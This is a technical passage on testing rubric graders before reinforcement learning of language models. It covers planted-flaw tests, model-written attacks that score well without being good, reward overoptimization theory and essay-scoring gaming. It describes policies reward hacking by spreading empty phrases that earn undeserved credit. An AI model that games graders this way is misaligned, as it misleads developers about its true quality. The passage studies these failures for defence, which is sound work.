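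The loss stays moderate because this grader only confuses good responses with each other. A bad response that received a top score would cause a larger loss. The formula weights responses by the grader's score, not their true quality, so a check has to include the responses the grader scores highly, whether or not they are good.

Zhang and colleagues then improved rubrics by showing GPT-4.1 pairs of strong responses and asking it to add criteria that distinguished them. In one medical case, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, which only one of them met. The table shows how often rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's own preference between two responses, for pairs from a stronger model and pairs from a weaker one. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the responses of a policy trained on health questions with each kind of rubric over those of a fixed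 opponent.

| Responses used to improve the rubric | Accuracy, stronger pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Every rubric did much worse on the stronger pairs. Ties counted as wrong, so accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Accuracy rose by up to nine points on the stronger pairs and by less than four on the weaker ones, and the win rate mostly rose with it. In longer training runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics from a single pair peaked early and then declined, while rubrics from varied responses delayed the decline.

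This mostly supports the theory, although the rubrics from varied models produced the best policy despite slightly lower accuracy on the stronger pairs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well any rubric matches physicians' judgments. Only the rubrics changed, so the experiment shows the value of criteria that distinguish between strong responses but doesn't test whether a more accurate grader would help.

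### What a ranking check should report

The developer should sample several responses to each prompt from the policy it is about to train. Responses from different models are easier to tell apart, and deliberately bad ones are easier still. Physicians should compare the responses without seeing the rubric or the grader's scores.

Four results matter most:

- The within-prompt correlation, calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from both the grader's and the physicians' scores.
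- The tie rate for the grader and for the physicians. A tie that physicians share may mean that the responses are equally good, while one that only the grader reports is lost information.
- Top-choice accuracy, the share of prompts where the grader's favorite is also the physicians' favorite, next to the figure for random choice (25% with four responses).
- Pairwise accuracy among the responses that the grader scores highest, for example the top four of sixteen.

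The last figure is usually lower than accuracy on random pairs, even for a good grader, because the top responses resemble each other. As with single criteria, it should be reported next to how often two physicians agree on the same pairs.

Such a check needn't take very long. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a single response with a rubric, but only 1.9 minutes to compare two responses. At that speed, one physician could compare every pair among the top four responses to each of 200 prompts in about 38 hours.

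## Testing the grader on deliberately flawed responses before training

Ordinary responses contain very few failures on rare safety criteria, so writing failures is much quicker than collecting them. The tester makes one controlled change to a response that experts accept, then checks that the grader's verdict changes when, and only when, it should.

### Sensitivity and invariance

In a sensitivity test, the tester removes or alters something a criterion requires, so the correct verdict changes from "met" to "not met". For a criterion with negative weight, the tester instead adds the fault it penalizes, and the verdict should change from "not met" to "met". In an invariance test, the tester changes something the criterion doesn't depend on, such as word order or layout, and the verdict should stay the same.

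The sensitivity score is the share of flawed versions that the grader rejects, counting only cases where it credited the original. Without that condition, a grader that marked everything as not met would get a perfect score. The invariance score is the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged. A grader that credits everything scores 100% on invariance and 0% on sensitivity, so neither score is very informative on its own.

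The same test measures the grader's gain on near misses. If the grader credits 95% of originals and 20% of flawed versions, the gain is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If the gain is much lower on near misses than on ordinary responses, the grader's good agreement with experts came largely from failures that were easy to spot.

A grader may also change some verdicts when it judges the same unedited response again, so an imperfect invariance score may partly reflect randomness. To measure this, the tester should have the grader judge each unedited response twice. Experts need to confirm the correct verdict for every edited response, ideally without knowing what changed, because a tester may delete a phrase when the response makes the same point elsewhere.

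One edit can test several criteria at once. If it affects only one of a rubric's seven criteria, the grader's verdicts on the other six should stay the same. This is worth checking when the grader judges all the criteria in one call, since a flaw under one criterion may lead it to judge the others more harshly.

### Which flaws to plant

The failures that Mahmoud and colleagues collected from their training runs provide a plan for the sensitivity tests. Across four runs they found 53,447 cases where the training grader newly credited a criterion that all three panel models rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the graders' explanations, then wrote one sentence on the structural reason for the mistake, leaving out the medical or scientific content. Clustering these sentences produced three classes, each with two subtypes:

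| Class | Share | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criteria | 36.0% | A required part is missing (32.9%); a required list has too few items (3.1%) |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | The grader infers a claim that the response never makes (17.9%); the claim lacks its required reason or qualifier (16.6%) |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The response covers the topic but not the specific claim (21.1%); it states a related but different concept (8.3%) |

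The dosing criterion from the bicarbonate example, about 150 mEq over the first four hours, can illustrate all three. Suppose the response has already given the full deficit as 780 mEq, and the tester varies only the next sentence:

| Next sentence | Test | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Give about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours." | Original | Met |
| "Give about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate." | Partly met compound | Not met |
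| "Replace only a small part of this over the first four hours." | Implied content | Not met |
| "Give about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate an hour over the first four hours." | Imprecise matching | Not met |
| "Over the first four hours, give about 150 mmol of sodium bicarbonate." | Invariance | Met |

In the third row, a grader may fill in the missing figure with the usual dose. The fourth row is the most dangerous because the patient would receive 600 mEq in four hours, yet the sentence contains every word and number in the accepted one. The last row gives the same dose in different units, since one millimole of bicarbonate is one milliequivalent. A grader that rejects it has added a requirement about units that isn't in the criterion.

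The shares in the first table aren't error rates. Partly met compound criteria may top the list because graders handle them badly, or just because compound criteria are common. The tester should therefore plant enough flaws of each class to estimate its error rate separately.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the mix of failure types barely changed over training. It was also similar in medicine and science, and for the weak and strong graders, although the weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits. Exploitation grew during training with the weak grader, but the additional cases fell into the same classes. A developer can therefore know before training starts which kinds of flaw to test, though not how common each will become.

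This evidence is limited because both training graders come from OpenAI and all four runs started from the same small Qwen model. The classes are also very broad, and GPT-5.4 had instructions to leave out the content that would distinguish one trick from another, so the policy could have moved from one phrase to a quite different one without changing the shares. The data also include only mistakes that the panel caught, so the plan doesn't cover flaws that the panel would miss too.

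### Agreement and resistance to attack

Instead of editing responses by hand, a developer can ask a model to write responses that score well without being good. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measured how often this works against general rubrics meant for many prompts. For each criterion, an attacker model wrote 500 responses intended to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 graded them from 0 to 10. A third model, which didn't see the scores, then decided whether each high-scoring response was genuine or an exploit. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of all *N* attacks that both scored at least 7 and were exploits:

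$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{score}_i \ge 7]\; V_i$$

Here *V* is 1 if the third model calls the response an exploit and 0 if it doesn't.

Roy and colleagues also measured how well three grader models agreed when they used the same rubrics. The next table compares five earlier methods of producing rubrics with their own, averaged over four datasets of human preferences:

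| Method that produced the rubrics | Agreement between graders (Krippendorff's alpha) | Verified Fool Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 33.0% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 43.9% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 46.4% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 50.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 51.7% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI have nearly the same agreement but very different fool rates. The contrast is sharper on one of the four datasets, where their alphas are 0.811 and 0.805 and their fool rates are 29.5% and 68.7%, respectively. Roy and colleagues conclude that high agreement between graders does not imply low exploitability. That contrast involves only seven criteria in total, and the agreement is between models, not experts. Still, the six averages give no evidence that agreement protects a rubric from attack, and the method with the least agreement also had the lowest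 fool rate.

Their repair experiment bears more directly on whether ordinary tests predict reliability under pressure. Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria to close the loopholes that attacks had found, once with a limit on how much agreement could fall and once without. They also measured how often a grader using each version picked the response that people had preferred from an ordinary pair:

| Version of the rubrics | Verified Fool Rate | Agreement between graders | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
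|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Repaired, agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Repaired, agreement unprotected | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

Testing only on ordinary pairs would show no difference between the three versions, and choosing by agreement would mean picking the most exploitable one.

The fool rates are uncertain. When three people checked the model that identified exploits, a majority agreed with 72.7% of its positive labels. If that figure held for all the rubrics, people would confirm only about 34 of the 46 percentage points in the first row. Roy and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because a stronger attacker might find more exploits, but false alarms raise the measured rate.

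### Is the rubric or the grader at fault?

A successful attack may mean that the grader misapplied the rubric, or that the rubric itself rewards a bad response. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) mostly found the second problem. Each of their 169 tasks consists of a few documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents don't support, which an honest response has to point out.

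One task requires an exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection, but the documents report no trials of this use. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as if the absence of trials proved that the drug doesn't work. An attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36. The grader had applied the rubric as written, so a test of agreement on single criteria would have missed the flaw in the rubric.

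To measure how common this is, Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and wrote an attack, an answer meant to score as high as possible on that rubric. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the attack and an honest answer. Claude Opus 5 then checked the attack against a certificate, which lists the claims the documents do and do not support. An attack succeeded if it violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest answer.

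Attacks succeeded on 8 to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen because at least two of three reference models had already failed on them, the range was 36 to 98%. None of the 45 attacks succeeded against rubrics written directly from the certificates. This result is partly by construction, since the final check used the same certificates.

Changing the grader made little difference. On 60 sets of a rubric, an attack and an honest answer, switching the grader to Claude Sonnet or Opus changed whether the attack scored at least as high as the honest answer in four cases. None of these changed whether the attack counted as successful. However, only 10 of the 60 attacks violated the certificate, so the check had little chance to reveal a difference.

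The success rate depended heavily on which model checked the certificates. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, it was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the benchmark's authors rated 40 answers and agreed with the original checker on 38, but this doesn't show which of the three models is right about the disputed attacks. Developers who use model-written attacks therefore need experts to judge at least a sample of them, or they may be measuring the checker's strictness.

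The results also varied between rubrics for the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks, attacks succeeded against some rubrics but not others. A developer using prompt-specific rubrics should therefore test the exact rubrics that training will use, not a fresh set from the same model.

### Attacking and repairing before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use such attacks to improve rubrics before a policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a model-written rubric and alternates between attacking and repairing it. An attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. RubricArmor accepts the revision if the flawed response no longer gets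 full marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the final rubrics on nine sets of paired responses with known preferences:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written in one step | 70.11% |
| Adversarial aim, but no written responses | 71.69% |
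| Written responses, but no adversarial aim | 72.80% |
| Best earlier method | 73.97% |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.09% |

Together the two components add about seven points, more than the sum of their separate gains. Writing out a complete response that exploits the rubric seems to help more than just thinking about possible loopholes or writing ordinary responses. Policies trained with these rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

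These results show that the rubrics improved, but accuracy on existing pairs doesn't measure resistance to attack, and experts didn't check the repairs. The condition for accepting a repair is also rather weak. In a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, a flawed response that fails one of them still gets 0.9. That response would outrank an honest one that failed two criteria, and GRPO would favor the flawed one.

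Controlled changes can also test methods for finding faults in rubrics. Aich and colleagues made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics, for example by merging or deleting criteria. On the 480 versions in their main test, a simple classifier that used measured changes from the undamaged rubric correctly identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to inspect rubrics directly, scored 56.7%. The classifier had an advantage because Claude never saw the undamaged rubric. Claude also recognized undamaged rubrics as sound only 18% of the time, so a developer who tested it only on damaged rubrics would have missed its main weakness.

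### Best-of-*n* selection as a preview of training

Unlike an attacker, who looks for the grader's flaws on purpose, a policy in training reaches them by repeating whatever scored well. Best-of-*n* selection, which samples *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one the grader scores highest, imitates a little of that pressure without any training. Experts then grade the selected responses alongside randomly chosen responses to the same prompts, without knowing which are which.

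Experts are more likely to see rare exploits when they read best-of-n winners than when they read random responses. In the earlier invented case, one response in a hundred gets unearned credit for the phrase "correct the acidosis cautiously". An expert reading 200 random responses would see the phrase about twice. If that credit is always enough to win, about 15% of best-of-16 winners will contain the phrase, or 30 out of 200. With 64 responses per prompt, nearly half of the winners would contain it.

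To test both the grader and the rubric, the experts should grade each response with the rubric and also, without using the rubric, compare each winner with the random response to the same prompt. At the speed of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, grading 400 responses with the rubric would take about 31 hours. Repeating the test with *n* set to 4, 16 and 64 shows whether the experts' grades keep rising along with the grader's.

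A grader's error rate usually looks higher among winners, the responses it scores highest, even if its errors are random. Suppose all sixteen responses to a prompt truly meet five of ten criteria, and the grader gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently. A random response has 0.5 unearned credits on average, while the winner has about 1.7 because the response the grader overrates most wins. Scattered errors like these give the policy little to learn. Errors are more worrying when many winners earn undeserved credit in the same way, for example by including the same type of vague warning.

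Qin and colleagues ran a small version of this test in which a model, rather than experts, checked the chosen answers. For 18 of their hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the grader picked the best. The grader picked a dishonest answer only in the five tasks where none of the answers was honest. Overall, 27.8% of its choices violated the certificate, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. Rubrics that were vulnerable to deliberate attacks were therefore still useful for choosing among ordinary answers.

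This is only mild reassurance about training. Zero failures in 13 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 21%, and an exploit that appears in 1% of responses would show up in five samples only about 5% of the time. Best-of-*n* also selects only from what the starting policy already writes, while training can reinforce responses that the starting policy would almost never produce until they are common.

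### What planted flaws miss

Hand-made flaws cover only what the tester thought of, so the result can depend on which flaws the tester chose. In Qin and colleagues' tests with rubrics from three Claude models, attacks succeeded on 52 to 60% of tasks where the documents contained too little evidence, but never on tasks where the question had a false premise. Testing only false premises would have made the rubrics look safe.

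Using a model as the attacker widens the search, but the model won't always carry out the attack. When Qin and colleagues asked one to argue that clearly answerable questions couldn't be answered, it refused in 11 of 36 cases and gave the correct answer. Training reinforces any response that scores well, so a policy can find loopholes that such an attacker misses. These attackers could also read the rubric, while a policy normally sees only the prompt and learns from the scores, so attacks can expose loopholes that training would never find.

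Flaws added by editing may also be too easy to catch. Deleting a reason can leave a "therefore" with nothing before it, and a false sentence may contradict the correct ones around it. A grader could detect these inconsistencies without checking the criterion. A policy's own flawed responses are usually fluent and consistent, since the policy wrote them in one piece. High sensitivity to clumsy edits is therefore weak evidence that the grader will catch the policy's own flaws, but low sensitivity is a clear reason not to train with it.

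Best-of-*n* winners can supply more natural test cases. When experts find that the grader credited a winner for a criterion it doesn't meet, the tester can add the missing content and have experts confirm that the revised response meets the criterion. The original and revised responses then form a new sensitivity test, using a flaw that the policy produced and the grader has already missed.

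## Why optimization can break a grader that agreed with experts

A grader misgrades best-of-*n* winners more often than random responses, even if its errors are random. Training selects for high scores much more strongly than best-of-*n* does. Whether this breaks a validated grader depends on the kind of errors it makes, and two graders that agree equally well with experts can make very different kinds of errors.

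### Selecting high scores also selects errors

Write the grader's score *S* for a response as its true quality *Q* plus an error *E*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The expected quality of a response with score *s* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[S]\big)$$

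Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the grader's error has a standard deviation of 0.05. Quality then accounts for 0.01/0.0125, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and the correlation between score and quality is √0.8, or about 0.89. A response that scores 0.2 above average is therefore expected to be 0.16 better than average and overrated by 0.04. In this case, a test before training is a good guide to the results of training, because the same 80% of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, however high the score.

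Now take another grader that makes no error on 99% of responses but overrates the remaining 1% by 0.5. Its errors also have a standard deviation of 0.05, and its scores also correlate with quality at 0.89. The table shows how much better the best-of-*n* winner is than a random response:

| Responses per prompt | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, rare large errors | Winners that are overrated by 0.5 |
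|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +0.16 | +0.15 | 15% |
| 64 | +0.21 | +0.13 | 47% |
| 1,000 | +0.29 | +0.15 | nearly all |

The two graders are about equally useful when choosing from 16 responses. With 64, the grader with rare large errors picks worse responses than it did with 16. With 1,000, it is only choosing the best of the ten or so responses it overrates.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove an extreme version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. When errors are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the starting policy and being no better than it. If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy raises quality without limit.

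A rubric reward lies between 0 and 1, so it can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents the extreme case. But the table shows that rare errors can still do a lot of damage within that range.

A grader's errors also need to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for high scores fails to find the best responses. The grader is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest scores then go to middling responses that were lucky. Kwa and colleagues say that the quality of the selected responses approaches the average as selection gets stronger. It actually approaches one standard deviation above average, because the best of the middling responses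 need the least luck to score highly, but selection still misses every response better than that. This pattern is plausible for rubric graders, since near misses are harder to judge than clearly good or bad responses.

### How training multiplies a rare flaw

The penalized training that Zhang and colleagues analyzed also shows how a rare flaw can spread. For a given prompt, it looks for the policy *π* that maximizes

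$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where *r* is the reward, *π*₀ the starting policy and *β* the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total, so *r*(*y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) must be the same for every response. Rearranging gives

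$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses have some habit that earns 0.3 in undeserved reward, and the responses are otherwise alike. Optimization multiplies the odds of the habit by exp(0.3/*β*). With *β* = 0.05, that factor is e⁶, or about 403, which raises the odds from 1:99 to about 4:1, or 80% of responses. The average reward rises by 0.24 with no improvement in quality.

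In the bicarbonate example, the grader adds 4/15, or 0.27, to the reward when it wrongly counts "correct the acidosis cautiously" as the required explanation. That is enough to increase the share of responses containing the phrase from 1% to 68%.

The result is very sensitive to the penalty, because halving *β* squares the factor. For a habit that earns 0.3:

| Share of responses at the start | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.05 | *β* = 0.025 |
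|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 94% |

An agreement check before training would barely detect the flaw. Suppose the rubric has ten criteria, and the grader wrongly credits the most important one, which carries 30% of the weight, whenever the habit appears. Before training, this affects one verdict in a thousand. If the grader would otherwise agree with experts on 90% of verdicts, the flaw lowers agreement to about 89.9%. Measuring agreement to within 0.1 points would take about 350,000 independent labels. After training, the same grader using the same rubric agrees with experts on only about 83% of verdicts, and it is wrong about the most important criterion in at least four of five responses.

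The calculation assumes that the policy can earn this reward only by using the empty phrase. Suppose instead that 20% of the starting policy's responses contain a proper explanation, 1% contain the empty phrase, and both kinds earn a reward of 0.3. Training multiplies both shares by the same factor. With *β* = 0.05, proper explanations rise to 94% of responses and the phrase to only 5%. If just 0.1% of responses had a proper explanation at the start, the phrase would reach 74% and proper explanations 7%. False positives are therefore most dangerous on criteria that the starting policy seldom meets, and developers should test the grader most thoroughly on those.

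The formula also describes where training would end up without showing how long it takes, and a policy can't learn from a habit it never produces. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bonus for one habit to a rubric reward. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the other two, the habit was too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

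### Overoptimization in learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of this problem, using learned reward models instead of rubrics. A learned reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold reward.

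The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and *a* and *b* for constants that depend on the proxy, two curves fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

In both, *a* reflects the early gains and *b* how quickly errors outweigh them. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at half the distance at which all the gains disappear. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of the corresponding distance, so its decline is more gradual.

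Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed it with *n* up to 60,000. The coefficient *b* fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

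If errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, expected quality would always rise with the score, so such errors can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, so they also suspect that errors and quality are related.

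One result in the paper supports validating graders before training. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this when selecting the best of 1,000 responses. But the held-out pairs came from the starting policy, and all the proxies had the same design and learned from the same gold model. Rubric graders from different developers probably differ more in the kinds of errors they make than these proxies did.

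More data helps learned reward models surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The KL divergence worth allowing also grows with log *M*. Moving further risks overoptimization.

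None of this gives a stopping point for a rubric grader. The grader usually relies on a general language model not trained on comparisons for the task, so *M* has no obvious equivalent. Rubrics do offer some protection. The reward can't exceed 1, so a policy that already gets full marks gains no reward by going further. Longer answers don't score higher unless the grader wrongly counts the extra text as required content. A trick also has to work on many rubrics before it can spread to most prompts.

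But these experiments measure only how well the proxy predicts the gold reward, so they don't cover the harm from criteria missing from a rubric. The curves are a reason to expect quality to peak at some point in a long run, but a developer can't use them to predict when.

### Why low average error isn't a guarantee

The average error after training is the average error before training with each response's error multiplied by the ratio of the response's new frequency to its old one. In the example with the 1% habit, the average error starts at 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. Training makes responses with the habit 80 times as common, which raises the average error to 0.24. In general, if training makes no response more than *k* times as likely, the average size of the error can grow by a factor of at most *k*. Without a limit on *k*, a low average error before training puts no useful limit on the error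 afterwards.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the quality shortfall from best-of-*n* selection shrinks only with the two-thirds power of the reward model's error. In that case, making the error eight times smaller makes the shortfall only four times smaller. The proof uses errors on responses that are rare under the starting policy and appear only when *n* is large. The guarantees are better when the starting policy already produces every good response reasonably often.

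*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows the same breakdown in practice. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a sensible stand-in for short commutes as long as cars drive as people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left everyone on the ramps stuck. In all five environments tested, the stand-in correlated with the true reward under ordinary behavior, but optimizing it without any penalty gave a worse result than the starting policy.

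### Why accuracy alone doesn't make a good training signal

A grader can also rank every pair of responses correctly and still be a poor reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the rewards barely differ among the responses the policy is likely to write. The lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another.

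Razin and colleagues tested this on a small language model, with a strong reward model standing in for human preferences. They compressed the strong model's scores without changing their order, producing a reward with perfect accuracy and low variance. This reward improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one of these less accurate models worked better than the strong model itself. With longer training, its gains leveled off sooner and could reverse, so accuracy still mattered.

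GRPO removes part of this problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes any uniform compression of the scores. It can't help if the scores are tied.

Which reward model looked more accurate also depended on the test responses. A model trained on existing response pairs was right on 76% of such pairs but only 59% of pairs from the policy. One trained on the policy's own pairs was right on 63% of existing pairs and 66% of the policy's. A developer testing both on existing pairs would have picked the first, but Razin and colleagues found that models with its pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, where the reward rises without a matching rise in quality.

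### When earlier agreement does carry over

These results show what can go wrong, and there are several conditions under which it doesn't. One is limited optimization. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement that uses only quantities a developer could estimate. If *r* is the correlation between reward and quality over the starting policy's responses, then

$$\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\sigma_Q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in reward}}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

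Here *χ*² measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of how many times more likely each has become, minus 1.

If a grader has *r* = 0.89 and the policy stops writing the lower-scoring half of its responses, each remaining response becomes twice as likely, so *χ*² is 1. With normally distributed scores, the reward rises by 0.80 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.39. Agreement measured before training does protect the policy in this case. For the policy whose habit spread from 1% to 80%, *χ*² is about 64. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2, the theorem allows quality to fall by as much as 2.7 standard deviations, even if the correlation before training is the same.

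A KL penalty is the usual way to limit how far training moves the policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.4. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.2, while the best penalty raised it to 16.8. But that penalty was the best of several strengths as judged by the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

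Another condition is that the grader's errors are small for every response the policy could learn to write. Suppose no error exceeds *c*, apart from a constant that applies to every response. The trained policy maximizes the grader's reward minus the penalty. Replacing the grader's scores with true quality changes any policy's total by at most *c*, apart from that constant, so the trained policy's true total is at most 2*c* below the best possible. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) gives a related bound on how far the trained policy can differ from the policy with the best true total. If *β* is 0.05 and no error exceeds 0.01, the best policy's responses are on average at most 1.5 times as likely under that policy as under the trained one. If errors can reach 0.3, the bound rises to about 160,000, which is too large to be useful.

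Yes-or-no rubrics can hardly meet this condition on a single grading, because one wrong verdict among ten equally weighted criteria puts the score off by 0.1. They might meet it on average over repeated gradings if the mistakes are rare and random.

Grader errors do the least harm when they don't depend on anything the policy can control. They slow training, but the policy can't learn to exploit them because no wording reliably earns undeserved credit. A grader that agrees with experts 90% of the time and errs at random can therefore be a safer reward than one that agrees 99% of the time but always gives undeserved credit for a particular phrase.

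## Automated essay scoring: agreement with human raters, then gaming

Long before anyone trained a language model on rubric scores, testing companies validated essay-scoring programs by measuring their agreement with human raters. They used the programs in large exams, and then had to deal with people who wrote for the program instead of for a reader.

The first automated essay scoring program, Project Essay Grade, appeared in 1966. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman recalls that advocates originally justified these programs by how closely they replicated human scores. Decades later, *An Evaluation of the IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System*, by Rudner, Garcia and Welch, still described agreement with human raters as the "prime measure of performance" for a commercial scorer that the GMAT, the business school admissions test,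 would use in 2006.

### How developers fit a scorer to human scores

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used a scorer called e-rater since 1999. Programs of this kind compute numerical features of the text and combine them into a score. As Barkaoui and Woodworth note, the combination is usually linear:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + \sum_k b_k f_k$$

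Each *f* is a feature, such as the rate of grammatical errors, and each *b* is its weight. People score a sample of essays, and the developer chooses the weights that bring the formula's scores closest to theirs. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with a small set of features and a single scoring model for all the prompts in a test. Its developers could also set the weights entirely by expert judgment.

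The features are stand-ins for good writing. Suppose a scorer adds 0.6 points for every 100 words and subtracts 0.5 points for each grammatical error per 100 words (these weights are invented). It could predict human scores fairly well on honest essays, because students with more to say tend to write more. But a student who repeats a 200-word passage gains 1.2 points for length, while the error rate barely changes. A human reader would be unlikely to give extra credit for the repetition.

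The real e-rater had weaknesses of this sort. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) examined notable gaps between the average scores from e-rater and from human raters for some demographic groups on the GRE. ETS research into the causes suggested that e-rater penalized grammatical errors too lightly, tended to score long essays too high and sometimes gave content too little weight.

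### Quadratic weighted kappa and the acceptance standards

Essay scores have several levels, so a one-point disagreement should count for less than a four-point one. The usual measure, as Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena note in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Write *O* for the number of essays to which the human gives score *i* and the machine gives score *j*. Write *E* for the number expected if each gave out the same scores as before, but at random. With *N* possible scores,

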